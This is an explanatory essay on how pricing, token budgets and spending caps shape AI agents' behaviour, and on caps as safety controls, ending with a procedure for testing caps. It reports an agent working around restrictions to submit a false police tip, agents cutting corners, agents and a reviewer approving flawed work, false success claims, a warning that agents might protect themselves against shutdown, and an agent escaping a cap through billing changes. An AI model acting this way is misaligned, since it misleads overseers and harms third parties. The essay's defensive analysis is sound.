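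Each change addressed a real complaint but left buyers with a different uncertainty. With a fee per resolution, customers no longer have to predict actions, but they have to agree on what counts as a resolution. *Agentforce Help Agent*, based on interviews with two Salesforce executives, advises buyers to get the definition in writing and to settle who measures resolutions, since people have an incentive to manipulate any number that determines a payment.

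Salesforce also changes what it charges for to suit the customer. Salesforce executive Kishan Chetan said that a business with 100,000 members could pay a monthly fee for each member and receive unlimited resolutions. That is a subscription, so Salesforce would again save money whenever the agent did less.

Salesforce has agreed to buy Fin for $3.6 billion, so it may soon own two agents that are priced per resolution, each with its own definition of a resolution. One costs about half as much as the other. Neither price depends on what a resolution is worth to the customer. In August 2026, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that large customers could instead sign contracts based on the extra revenue or savings that Agentforce produced. He would like to charge $2 when the agent has earned the customer $20 or $40.

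A share that small wouldn't necessarily pay for careful work. In the earlier $20 job, even the first token wasn't worth its cost to the seller unless the fee was at least $2.50. The buyer and seller would also have to agree on how much the agent had earned. Stripe warns that an increase in sales may come from a change to the product, a marketing campaign or the time of year. Benioff nevertheless said that flexible pricing had helped Salesforce sign very large deals, and that sellers can charge very high prices this way.

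## How prices and budgets reach the agent's behaviour

The $2 that Benioff wants for $20 of results would go to Salesforce, not to the model doing the work. A price can change what an agent does only if somebody uses it to change something that affects the model, such as its training, its settings or the text it reads. For example, a seller that replaces a price per token with a flat monthly fee may now want shorter runs, but the new price won't shorten them unless somebody makes such a change.

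| Route | What might change after the switch | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in training | The next model earns less reward for a long run than for a short one with the same result | Model developer |
| Default effort | New sessions start at medium effort instead of high | Seller |
| Seller's instructions | The harness tells the agent to keep its work brief | Seller |
| Customer's instructions | Customers stop economising and ask for several versions of everything | Customer |
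| Visible budget | The agent reads a countdown of the tokens it has left | Seller or customer |

The customer tends to ask for longer runs because extra work is now free, as it was for the Copilot users who told their agents to go as far as possible. A reseller can't influence the agent's behaviour through training unless it trains its own models.

### Treating the agent as if it were paid

One can avoid these details by treating an agent as if it maximised payment minus cost, as Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen propose. They reason that companies that sell agents try to maximise profit, and that their agents may do the same, either because the companies designed them to or because the agents absorbed the companies' goals in training. They concede that this partly conflates agents with their providers, and say that agents respond to money less predictably than people do, in ways that depend on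 training.

In a 2023 paper, Horton, Filippas and Manning used language models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments. Their results support the claim that models can understand incentives. But a model that can work out what a paid worker would do won't necessarily do the same when it repairs code.

The other is the decline in Claude Code's performance after Anthropic let the model decide how long to think and lowered the default effort. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue that these changes made the agent more frugal and its provider more profitable. But Anthropic chose both settings, so the episode shows a company changing an agent's behaviour, not an agent responding to payment. In addition, lower effort helps Anthropic's profits mainly when customers pay a flat fee.

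A usage limit and a trained habit of stopping early can produce the same result in any single run. In the $20 job, a seller paid $6 per success does best if the agent stops after 1.75 million tokens, whichever of the two makes it stop. Because a seller can set a different limit for each plan, running the same jobs through a subscription and at token prices would reveal differences in those limits. It would miss a trained habit that shortened both sets of runs, since the habit stays with the model under every plan.

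### Training and effort

A developer could make training reflect the price of tokens by subtracting a small penalty for each token from the reward for a correct result. The formula for the $20 job gives a rough idea of the effect. If a success earns a reward of 1 and each million tokens reduces the reward by 0.05, the agent does best to stop after 4.16 million tokens, which is the efficient length. If the penalty is 0.15 per million, it does best to stop after 1.96 million, and its success rate falls from 70% to 50%.

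This arithmetic shows only that the training route could work. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen give no example of a developer choosing such a charge to suit its price list. A developer could also have other reasons to discourage long runs, such as getting results to customers sooner.

No single charge would suit every customer either. If a success were worth $200 instead of $20, the efficient run would use 8.8 million tokens, but an agent trained with a charge of 0.05 would still stop after 4.16 million. Effort settings let sellers and customers adjust when the agent stops after it has been trained.

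In Smékal's experiment, an average run at maximum effort cost almost five times as much as one at low effort. The extra spending can't have bought many more successes on the easier tasks. Kimi K3 solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time across all three effort levels combined, so it would have solved about 94% of the low-effort runs even if every failure happened there. On such tasks, a seller paid by the token would earn far more from a high default, while a seller paid a flat fee would save most of its costs with a low one. The experiment shows how much the effort setting affects cost, but sellers' reasons for choosing a particular default can only be inferred.

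The customer's wording also matters more when effort is low. Removing the worked examples of correct behaviour from a task description increased the number of turns by 20.1% at low effort but only 2.1% at maximum effort. A seller that lowers the default effort therefore gives customers more reason to write careful requests, and those who don't will lose part of the saving to extra turns.

Customers can usually change the effort level, but doing so late in a run is expensive. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* advises choosing the model and effort before starting, because changing either one partway through can make the cached text unusable. At turn 50 of the example run with Fable 5.2, storing that text again would cost about $1.20, while reading it from the cache would cost 2 cents. A customer who realises that late that the setting is wrong may reasonably decide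 to keep it.

### Instructions and promises of a bonus

Sellers can also change an agent's standing instructions without changing the model. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's instructions for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. If the removed instructions totalled 8,000 tokens, the cut would save about 24 cents on the 100-turn example run.

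In April, by contrast, Anthropic added a single instruction to write less, and it weakened the agent's results on one evaluation. A customer can't judge the effect of a change from how much text the seller added or removed.

Customers could try promising the agent a reward. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (November 2026), Jipu Su tested this on 60 short tasks, such as finding a time for a meeting or answering a question from several documents. Su compared a neutral prompt with one that told the agent its "bonus and continued employment" depended on success, using the same small DeepSeek model and the same limits for both. A program checked every answer. The agent solved 54 tasks with the neutral prompt and 52 with the promise, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62).

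The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The agent solved every task in three of the four categories, so only the 15 scheduling tasks left room for improvement. It also attempted each task only once with each prompt. Still, the result does not support the idea that agents work better when someone promises them money.

### Measuring the response to a contract

Su argues that a contract term is a real incentive only if it meets three conditions: the customer can set it and the agent knows about it before acting; it depends on a verified result; and it changes what the agent can do or what it receives. A promised bonus that nobody pays fails this test, but a larger token allowance that the agent earns by passing independent checks would meet it.

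Su's main measure is elasticity, the percentage change in value per dollar divided by the percentage change in a contract term. To measure it, the customer changes one term on randomly chosen tasks and keeps the other terms fixed. If a 25% larger token allowance raises value per dollar by 5%, the elasticity is 0.2.

Another measure, the gaming rate, is the share of claimed successes that are false. An agent that reports 90 successes when only 81 are real has a gaming rate of 10%. A third measure is how many tasks it takes for half the effect of a one-off change to fade, which indicates how often the customer would have to renew the incentive.

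Elasticity has a serious weakness as a measure of incentives because it doesn't isolate the agent's response to rewards. A stronger model solves more tasks whether or not it is told about the contract, and an agent that loses access to a tool will solve fewer. Both changes would produce an elasticity even if rewards had no effect on the agent's behaviour.

The other half of Su's experiment has the same problem. The harness sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a limit of 3,000 reasoning tokens instead of 1,200. It also allowed a second attempt at any task that failed its check. Success on the scheduling tasks rose from 60% to 100%, while the average cost per task rose by a factor of 4.8, assuming that the stronger model's tokens cost four times as much. The agents had better resources, but nothing in the result suggests they were responding to a reward. Because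 the model, the limit and the second attempt changed together, the experiment can't show which helped.

Su's larger gains come from a simulation of 3,000 tasks. Under the full contract, value per unit of cost rose from 7.09 to 16.67 and the gaming rate fell from 33% to 12%. But Su programmed the simulated agent to respond to bonuses and to the prospect of future work, so the simulation can't show whether a real agent would respond the same way.

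A more direct test would keep the model, tools, token limit and checks the same and change only what the agent reads about payment. The agent could be told in one group of runs that the customer pays by the token, in another that the customer pays per success, and in a third that the fee is fixed. The researcher would compare the tokens used, the checks run and the false reports of success. This would measure the agent's own response separately from any change the seller made to the agent's settings.

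If agents did respond to incentives, some rewards could create a safety problem. Su warns that making continued operation valuable to an agent also makes being shut down a loss for it, so a capable agent might learn to protect its position. His precautions include giving a new agent few permissions and making it easy for the customer to reset. He also points out that an agent that responds well to incentives will pursue the wrong goal more effectively if the customer measures the wrong thing.

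### Showing the agent its budget

There is better evidence that agents respond to a budget they can see. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied agents that answer difficult factual questions by searching the web and opening pages. Each agent could use each tool up to 100 times per question. Some agents never saw how many uses they had left, while others received the count after every tool result. The researchers tested three models on three sets of questions and repeated each test three times.

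Agents shown the count did better in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Without the count, Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average of only 14 searches on one set of questions before it decided it had found an answer or was stuck. The table shows its results on those questions under different limits.

| Limit per tool | Could the agent see the count? | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question | Correct | Cost per correct answer |
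|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents | 10.3% | 50 cents |
| 30 | No | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents | 10.5% | 76 cents |
| 100 | No | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents | 12.6% | 79 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents | 12.8% | 53 cents |

With a visible limit of 10, the agent matched the accuracy it had reached with a hidden limit of 100, at 31% lower cost. Compared with a hidden limit of 10, though, seeing the count raised its spending by 31%. The count led the agent to use more of a small budget, and to use it better. The agent opened almost twice as many pages, which is how it confirms details missing from search results, so there was no sign that it skipped checks to save calls.

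The running count may not explain all of the improvement, because agents that saw it also received advice on how to use it, and such advice might help even without a count. When at least 70% of the budget remained, the advice was to run three to five varied searches at once. Below 30%, it was to run one focused search. An agent that ran out of budget while still unsure was to answer "None".

Chance also affects results this close. Raising the hidden limit from 30 to 100 added less than half a search per question, yet accuracy rose by 2.1 points, about as much as in the tests of the visible count. The agreement across all nine comparisons is stronger evidence than any one of them.

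Liu and colleagues also built a more elaborate system that checks each proposed answer against the question, then decides, based on the remaining budget, whether to continue, change direction or start again. Even after an answer passes, the system makes new attempts until the budget runs out. On the same questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose to 24.6%, and each question cost about $1.10. Each additional correct answer over the ordinary agent with its hidden limit of 100 cost about $8.30.

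That may be a fair price for an important question, but it shows how a budget can become an amount to spend. A seller paid by the token would gain from encouraging customers to set generous budgets for such a system, though Liu and colleagues didn't study sellers' behaviour.

Agents also aren't very good at dividing a budget among the parts of a project. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment in which agents could predict which tasks needed more resources but didn't necessarily divide the money well. Results improved when an agent only estimated what each task would gain from more spending and an ordinary algorithm calculated the split. The advantage grew as the budget shrank from 80% to 30% of what an unrestricted run used, so help with planning seems to matter most when the budget is small.

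### Anthropic's token countdown

Developers can now set a budget for a whole run on several Claude models. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown that the model sees as it works, so it can prioritize and finish with a summary or progress report instead of stopping mid-action. The effort setting controls how thoroughly the model reasons about each step, while the task budget guides how much work it does in total. Task budgets are still in beta and don't work in Claude Code.

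The budget is advisory, so the agent may exceed it. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a separate spending cap for Anthropic's hosted agents that pauses a session when its cost reaches a set amount.

The countdown also differs from the bill because it counts each new piece of text, including tool results, only once, even when the harness resends it. The 100-turn example run adds 200,000 tokens to its starting context. With a task budget of that size, the countdown would show half the budget left after 50 turns. By then the Fable 5.2 run would have cost $2.85 of its eventual $6.52, with 56% of the cost still to come. Customers who want to limit spending in dollars have to convert between tokens and dollars themselves.

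Anthropic recommends first measuring token use without a budget, then setting the initial budget near the 99th percentile, a level that only one run in a hundred exceeds. This is a sensible way to maintain quality, but it will save little money on ordinary runs. A customer who wants to save more has to lower the budget and watch for when the results get worse.

### Hurrying near a limit

An agent may hurry even if nobody has given it a budget. Cognition found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tracked how much of its context window remained, and began summarising its work and making quicker decisions as the window filled. According to Fortune (2025), Cognition had seen the model cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was running out of space, even when plenty remained.

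Anthropic observed the same habit, which it called "context anxiety". Condensing the conversation didn't solve the problem, so its engineers had the harness start a fresh agent with notes from the old one. This helped, but the handovers took extra time and tokens. Anthropic's guide to its Claude 4 models also gave customers a sample prompt with the instruction "do not stop tasks early due to token budget concerns". Customers want finished work, so this advice isn't evidence of a profit motive, even though Anthropic earns more from longer runs when it charges by the token.

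When Anthropic used the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the early finishing disappeared and the fresh starts no longer served a purpose, according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*. Because the harness was the same, the change must have come from the model. This is good evidence that training can alter how an agent behaves near a limit, but it doesn't show which part of the training mattered or whether price was a factor. By July 2026, Cognition trusted Claude Fable 5 to work through the night, according to Anthropic's promotional account *Working at the frontier*.

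Newer models may still stop early when the budget really is too small. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Task budgets*, which covered Fable 5 and two recent Opus models, warned that an agent might refuse the job, do much less than the customer asked for or return a partial result. Its example was a budget of 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming. An immediate refusal is probably the best of these outcomes because the customer loses very little, whereas a partial result can use up the whole budget and still be useless.

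A mistake in the customer's software can have the same effect. If the software resends the full conversation and also subtracts earlier use from the budget, the countdown falls too quickly and the agent stops with money left. Only the model receives the countdown, so the customer may blame the model for stopping early.

A shrinking budget could also lead an agent to skip checks, because Anthropic's models reason less as the budget runs down and agents tend to check their work late in a run. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite reduced checking as an example of how an agent might sensibly adapt to a smaller budget. Checking less is reasonable only if the customer knows about it and can check the work some other way.

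An agent's report on its own work is a poor substitute for checking the work. Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was obviously mediocre. A separate reviewing agent was easier to make strict, but in early trials it found real faults, reasoned that they were minor and approved the work anyway.

It is still unclear whether a tight budget makes agents more likely to falsely claim they have finished. Liu and colleagues scored final answers, not the agents' accounts of what they had checked. In Su's experiment, false claims never exceeded 1.7% of claimed successes, but those tasks were short and the agents weren't watching a budget run out.

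Customers can test whether a visible budget changes an agent's behaviour by running the same tasks with no visible budget, a generous one and a tight one. For each run, they should record whether the agent ran its tests and whether its claim of success matches the result of a test it doesn't control. If the agent runs its tests nine times in ten with no visible budget but only six times in ten with a tight one, part of the saving from the tight budget comes from skipped checks. The customer should then raise the budget or pay for the tests separately.

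## Setting rate limits and spending caps as safety controls

Rate limits and spending caps act outside the model, so they still work when an agent gets stuck in a loop or obeys a malicious instruction on a web page. An agent can exceed a budget it is shown, but it can't continue once the provider refuses its requests. These controls limit usage, which is only loosely related to how much harm an agent can do.

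### An alert and a hard stop

Suppose a company leaves 20 agents running from 8 p.m. Friday to 8 a.m. Monday, and each spends $15 an hour. That rate is realistic, because an agent with the same costs as the Fable 5.2 example spends $14.47 an hour at three turns a minute. Over the 60 hours, they spend $18,000 in total.

With an alert at $500, the company gets an email at 9:40 on Friday evening. If nobody reads it until Monday, the bill is still $18,000. With a hard cap of $500, the provider starts refusing requests at 9:40 and the bill is about $500.

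A spending limit that stops use can look almost the same on a settings page as one that doesn't. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a monthly limit makes requests fail only if the customer turns on an option to enforce it. Copilot budgets for individual users always stop use once they are spent, but GitHub's *Budgets for usage-based billing* explains that budgets for a whole company, or for a group of users within it, do so only if someone turns on a setting that is off by default.

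GitHub gives the example of a company with 400 licences at $19 a month and a $5,000 budget. Its maximum bill is $12,600, because the budget covers only use beyond the credits that come with the licences. If the setting is off, the bill has no maximum.

Providers can also change a limit from a hard cap to an alert, or back. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes earlier OpenAI documentation in which a project's monthly budget only sent alerts. In another thread, *Project limits not being respected*, a customer wrote that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed that project limits no longer stopped use and that the documentation was wrong. OpenAI now offers hard limits again, but a customer who set a budget years ago should check whether it stops use or only sends alerts.

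### Where each limit acts

| Limit | What it restricts | What happens when an agent reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests or tokens per minute | Speed | Requests fail, usually for a short time |
| Five-hour or weekly allowance | A subscriber's use in that period | Work pauses, or continues at extra cost |
| Prepaid balance | Money paid in advance | Requests fail, unless the balance refills automatically |
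| Cap per run | One session | The session pauses |
| Cap per user | One person and their agents | That person waits for the next month or asks for more |
| Cap per project | One project | Only that project stops |
| Cap per account | Everything the company runs | All of its agents stop |

Per-minute limits do little to prevent slow, steady overspending. Anthropic's *Rate limits* allows organisations on the lowest standard tier to send Fable 5.2 up to 4,000 requests per minute, with per-minute limits of 500,000 tokens of fresh input and 100,000 of output. Once the 20 agents are running, together they make 60 requests per minute, using about 120,000 tokens of fresh input and 30,000 of output. They could spend the whole $18,000 without reaching any of these limits.

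Large customers can spend far more. On Anthropic's Scale tier, a company that used its full rate for Fable 5.2 would pay $72 a minute to cache new input and generate output. It would reach the tier's monthly cap of $200,000 in about 46 hours, which is shorter than the weekend in the example. Reading cached tokens would add to the bill, and Anthropic doesn't count those tokens toward the rate limit.

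A ramp limit, which restricts how quickly use can grow, is more useful against a sudden fault. Anthropic lets each organisation exceed its recent peak use per minute by only a fixed amount. If one agent suddenly started hundreds of subagents, many of their requests would fail at first. But the limit rises every minute as use grows. If recent use peaked at 100,000 input tokens per minute and the fixed amount were 50,000, the agents could reach the full 500,000 in eight minutes.

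A five-hour or weekly limit may not stop a subscriber's agents. If the subscriber has turned on paid use beyond the allowance, the agents continue until the money runs out or spending reaches a monthly limit. Claude subscribers can set the monthly limit to "unlimited", according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*.

A prepaid balance limits spending to the amount the customer has put in, unless it refills automatically. Google's *Billing* warns that every project on the account stops at once when the balance reaches zero. Both Google and OpenAI offer automatic refills. OpenAI's *How can I set up prepaid billing* says they are on by default during setup, though customers can turn them off or limit the monthly total.

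Per-user caps are better for finding out whose agents are overspending. In the weekend example, a company that gave each of 20 employees one agent and a $25 cap would also limit the total to $500, but a faulty agent could spend only $25. When a Copilot user reaches their budget, the run stops instead of continuing with weaker work from a cheaper model. An administrator can also set a user's budget to zero to block that user's agents immediately.

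### Payment history as an identity check

Providers usually let new customers spend less than established ones. Anthropic starts some new organisations below its standard limits to prevent fraud and abuse, then raises the limits as they use the service. Its standard tiers have monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000. The largest customers negotiate their own terms and have no cap.

Google introduced similar caps in 2026. An account can spend up to $250 a month at first, and up to $2,000 once the customer has paid $100 and three days have passed since the first payment. Once the customer has paid $1,000 and 30 days have passed, the cap rises to at least $20,000 and can be $100,000 or more. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says that these caps operate independently of any that customers set for their own projects.

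These checks make it harder for a fraudster to open an account and run up a huge bill within a day. They don't reveal much about what a reliable payer's agents will do. Someone who steals an access key from an established company also gets the high limits that the company earned.

Automatic upgrades can also let runaway spending raise the cap that was supposed to stop it. Google raises the cap as soon as an account qualifies, and PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* describes the upgrade as "automatic and immediate". Suppose a company made its first payment a week ago and lets its balance refill automatically. The 20 agents would use $100 in 20 minutes, and the payments for that use could move the account to the next tier before its spending reached $250. A company can prevent this with its own project cap and a limit on automatic payments.

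### When the billing data arrives late

A provider can enforce a spending cap only on spending it has already counted, so agents can exceed the cap when counting is delayed. If 20 agents together spend $5 a minute, they will exceed a $500 cap by $5 for every minute of delay.

| Delay | Overspend | Total bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $5 | $505 |
| 10 minutes | $50 | $550 |
| 24 hours | $7,200 | $7,700 |

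Google says billing data for project caps can arrive about 10 minutes late. OpenAI says only that its recorded spending can slightly exceed a hard limit. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, final costs for some services on Google's wider cloud platform may take more than a day to appear, so the company enforces caps using faster estimates. The customer still pays for any overspend.

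The estimates use list prices, without discounts, so a customer with a 30% discount and a $500 cap would reach the cap after spending only $350. This is safer than a cap that triggers late, but it may surprise someone who expected $500 of work.

Requests already under way also finish, and the customer pays for them. When the customer runs the harness, each request is one turn, so 20 agents would add only a couple of dollars. Hosted agents, which run on the provider's computers, can add more, and Google warns that agent sessions may exceed a project cap. If each of the 20 agents had two hours left in its session and the provider let them all finish, they would add $600, which is more than the cap.

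### Reports of runaway bills

Well-documented cases of runaway spending are scarce. Most reports come from angry customers whose accounts nobody else can inspect. In the OpenAI forum post *[CRITICAL BILLING BUG] $563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account*, a customer reported a debt of more than 100 times their prepaid balance. The customer said OpenAI had charged them for 23 million tokens while refusing requests. They quoted an explanation that prepaid credits "do not always function as an immediate hard stop".

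The charge was about $25 per million tokens. That would be high for a long agent run that mostly rereads cached text, so the customer may have been using an expensive model with little caching. The customer's figures alone don't show whether the bill was correct. The explanation they quoted is consistent with OpenAI's general warning that enforcement takes time, but hundreds of dollars is a large overspend on a $5 balance.

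Augment Code had a customer who cost it almost $15,000 a month. This case is more reliable than the forum customer's because the company reported it about its own accounts. Here, a hard cap would have protected the seller rather than the customer, unlike in the forum case.

Caps can also fail by blocking requests too early. A customer on Google's developer forum wrote in *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026) that Google had been refusing their requests for 15 hours, although they had spent only ¥9,089. The displayed total may have been out of date, since Google's cost graphs can lag by up to 24 hours. If an agent monitors something important, stopping it by mistake could do more damage than overspending.

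### How a cap can disappear

An administrator may raise a cap to let an urgent job finish and forget to lower it afterwards. On Google Cloud, it's also easy to leave a cap off by accident, because a cap lifted by hand stays off for the rest of the month unless someone also increases the amount. A company that lifts its $500 cap on the third of the month, intending to spend another $50, could have no cap for the next four weeks.

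On Google Cloud, moving a project to another billing account also removes its spending caps, even one that is currently blocking use. An agent that manages cloud projects might have permission to do this, and it could do so without intending to escape its budget. If told to restore a stopped service, it could find that changing the billing settings works.

Some caps don't cover all the work a customer expects them to. Anthropic lets organisations set limits for separate workspaces, but a limit on the default workspace may not count or stop sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents. The organisation-wide limit does both. A customer who tested the workspace limit only with ordinary requests might assume it also covered agent sessions.

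Falling prices also loosen a spending cap. In the Fable 5.2 example, $6.52 now pays for 100 turns, but it would have paid for only about 61 before Anthropic cut the price of cached input. A company that sets a cap partly to limit how much an agent can do should revise it when prices change, or limit turns instead of dollars.

### Does a smaller token budget limit dangerous abilities?

A spending cap can prevent an attack only if the attack costs more than the cap. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* reports that two models' successes, mostly on cybersecurity problems, seldom took more than 2.5 million tokens. If that figure includes text resent at every turn, the Fable 5.2 example would reach it after about 41 turns, at a cost of $2.29. A cap low enough to prevent most of those successes would also stop the ordinary 50-turn coding run, which costs $2.85.

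A spending cap might matter more in an attack on a real company than in test problems, which are usually smaller. A real attack may require the agent to find a weakness, gain access and move between many computers. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, whose tasks are not attacks, 58% of successes came in the first hour, and that hour cost about $8.70 per task. If long attacks followed the same pattern, a cap near that amount would prevent roughly two in five of the successful ones.

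An attacker can respond to a cap on each run by starting more runs. If each capped run has a 10% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Retries on the same hard task are rarely independent, so the true chance would be lower. But the attacker can have each run save notes for the next, so the attack can continue past any per-run cap.

Caps on whole accounts are harder to get around if the company can tell when one person has opened several accounts. This is the best safety argument for identity checks. Neither measure limits someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computers, where no provider can refuse a request.

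A developer testing whether a model can carry out attacks should use a budget well above the customer's cap. Smékal's coding experiment showed that a tight limit can stop many runs that would otherwise finish, so testing under one could make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

### Harm that costs less than a dollar

An agent can delete a database or publish a password with a single tool call that costs a few cents, so no practical spending cap would stop it in time.

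In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The tip ended up in spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, according to Fortune.

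An agent probably needs no more than about ten turns to fill in a web form. Ten turns of the Fable 5.2 example cost 63 cents, so a $500 cap would allow almost 800 such tips even at Fable's prices, and Haiku is a much smaller model. Anthropic described the impact of these incidents as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This addressed the problem directly, which a lower spending limit would not have done.

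Limits on actions such as submitting forms, sending emails and making payments should apply to the actions themselves. A company might let an agent read any number of websites but require a person's approval before it submits a form. It could also allow up to five emails an hour, or payments of up to $20 in total. These limits don't loosen when tokens get cheaper, as a cap on token spending would.

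### Stopping the work and the checks

A spending cap can stop an agent at any point in a task. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer records to a new database and has copied half of them when the provider stops it. The shop may then have some customers in each database and no note of which are where. A sudden stop would be much less dangerous if the shop kept using the old database until every record had been copied and checked.

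A stopped agent can also leave other charges running. Google Cloud's caps don't pause the fixed charges for rented computers and storage. If an agent rents a test server for $2 an hour and reaches its cap at 9:40 on Friday evening before shutting the server down, the company pays another $117 by Monday morning.

The same cap may stop the software that checks the agent. When a Google customer's prepaid balance reaches zero, every project on that billing account stops, including a separate project that runs an AI monitor. If the monitored agent also uses models from another company, it could keep working after its monitor stops.

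ChatGPT subscribers will face a smaller version of this problem from December 2026. Keverenge (2026) reports in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that ChatGPT, its Work agent and Codex will draw on a single allowance, except for quick "Instant" chats. A coding agent could use up the allowance overnight, leaving its owner unable to ask a stronger model to review the code.

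Reserving capacity for the monitor reduces this risk. Anthropic gives the example of an organisation with a limit of 40,000 input tokens per minute that restricts one workspace to 30,000, leaving 10,000 for its other workspaces. A company could run its agents in the restricted workspace and its monitor in another, with a separate spending cap for each. It would still need to keep total spending below the organisation's cap, since reaching that would stop both.

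A pause doesn't guarantee that anyone looks at the work. Anthropic's and Google's monthly caps reset on the first of the month. If the 20 agents reached a $500 cap on the evening of Friday, October 30, and their harness kept retrying, they could start again on Sunday, November 1, and spend another $500 before anyone returned to the office. A harness should therefore recognise the error for a spending cap and wait for a person to restart it. With Anthropic's tier caps, the harness has to check the more specific error code, because the general error type is the same as for an ordinary rate limit.

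### Who changes the limits, and why

A provider sets its standard limits for its own reasons, so customers who use them as a safety control depend on those reasons. On October 30, 2026, Anthropic renamed its $200 plan Ultra and removed the five-hour limit for verified accounts, leaving the weekly allowance unchanged, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Anthropic confirms on its help page that these accounts have only weekly limits.

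The five-hour limit had forced heavy users to pause. If each five-hour window provided a tenth of the weekly allowance, for example, agents working as fast as possible would have needed more than 45 hours to use it all. Without the limit, they could use the whole allowance on Friday night and then continue on paid credits if the customer had turned those on. Customers who relied on the pauses to check the agents' work lost that chance without changing a setting.

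Anthropic kept the limit for accounts it had not yet verified, to guard against fraud and abuse. 林 (2026), in *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制*, explains that verification is automatic and uses account and payment history. Customers who only confirm a phone number at checkout still have the temporary limit. These rules distinguish trusted customers from possible fraudsters, but a trusted customer's agent can get stuck in a loop just as easily.

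On the same day, OpenAI doubled usage limits on all three Pro plans and on Business Premium after customers objected to a planned cut, according to McNeal (2026) in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*. According to OpenAI's own page, however, subscribers to the $200 plan who already had the higher allowance kept it, and only those with the lower one had it doubled to match.

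A company can also tighten limits because of its computing capacity. When OpenAI brought back the five-hour limit for Plus subscribers in August, Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026) said the change would help the company manage its computing resources. A limit that changes with customer complaints and spare capacity may happen to be strict enough for safety one month and too loose the next.

Rate limits and spending caps serve purposes beyond revenue and capacity. Anthropic says its API limits exist to reduce misuse and accidental overspending as well as to share capacity fairly. A commercial motive can also help safety, because a provider that wants to keep its service running for everyone has good reason to make the limits work. Companies already have these controls, and customers can turn many of them on in a few minutes. Permission systems and monitoring take more work to build, and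 a monitor may miss what the agent is doing.

I expect a cap to be most useful against faults nobody foresaw. It eventually stops almost any agent that keeps making requests, whereas a rule against submitting forms prevents only that act. Customers should set their own cap with such faults in mind and treat the provider's limits as a backup that may change.

### A procedure for setting and testing a cap

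1. **Decide how much the company can afford to lose before someone responds.** If nobody works at weekends, the cap has to cover the whole weekend. Then subtract what the agents could spend before the provider enforces the cap. To keep the 20 agents within $500, with a delay of 10 minutes and a few dollars of unfinished requests, the company should set the cap at about $445.

2. **Set a separate cap for each run.** Trial runs with a high limit show what ordinary jobs cost. In the earlier example of 100 runs, where one cost $90 and the rest $10 or less, a cap of $15 would affect only the $90 run and save $75. The agent should save its progress regularly so that a person can inspect or continue that run.

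3. **Add caps for users, projects and the whole account.** The company should turn on enforcement wherever it is optional and either switch off automatic payments or limit their monthly total. Alerts at 50% and 80% of the cap are useful only if they reach someone who is awake and allowed to stop the agents.

4. **Keep the controls away from the agent.** Its account should not have permission to edit budgets, buy credits or move projects between billing accounts. The company should also remove spare access keys from files the agent can read, since a key to another account would let it continue after the first one stopped.

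5. **Limit harmful acts separately.** Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need their own permissions, however little they cost in tokens. Any automated monitor needs a budget that the working agent can't use up.

6. **Test the cap with a small amount.** One agent that costs $15 an hour should reach a $5 cap in 20 minutes. If the final bill is $7.50, the provider took another 10 minutes to stop it, and 20 such agents would overspend by about $50. The company should wait at least a day before relying on the bill, because late charges may still appear.

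7. **Check what the stop left behind.** Someone should look for half-finished changes and rented computers that are still running, and confirm that the monitor kept working. The test should include hosted agents and subagents if the company uses them. Raising the cap afterwards shows whether the agents restart without permission.

8. **Repeat the test after anything important changes.** This includes a new model, a price cut, an update to the harness or a change in the provider's plans. If anyone lifts the cap to finish an urgent job, they should set a new one before leaving the agents alone again.
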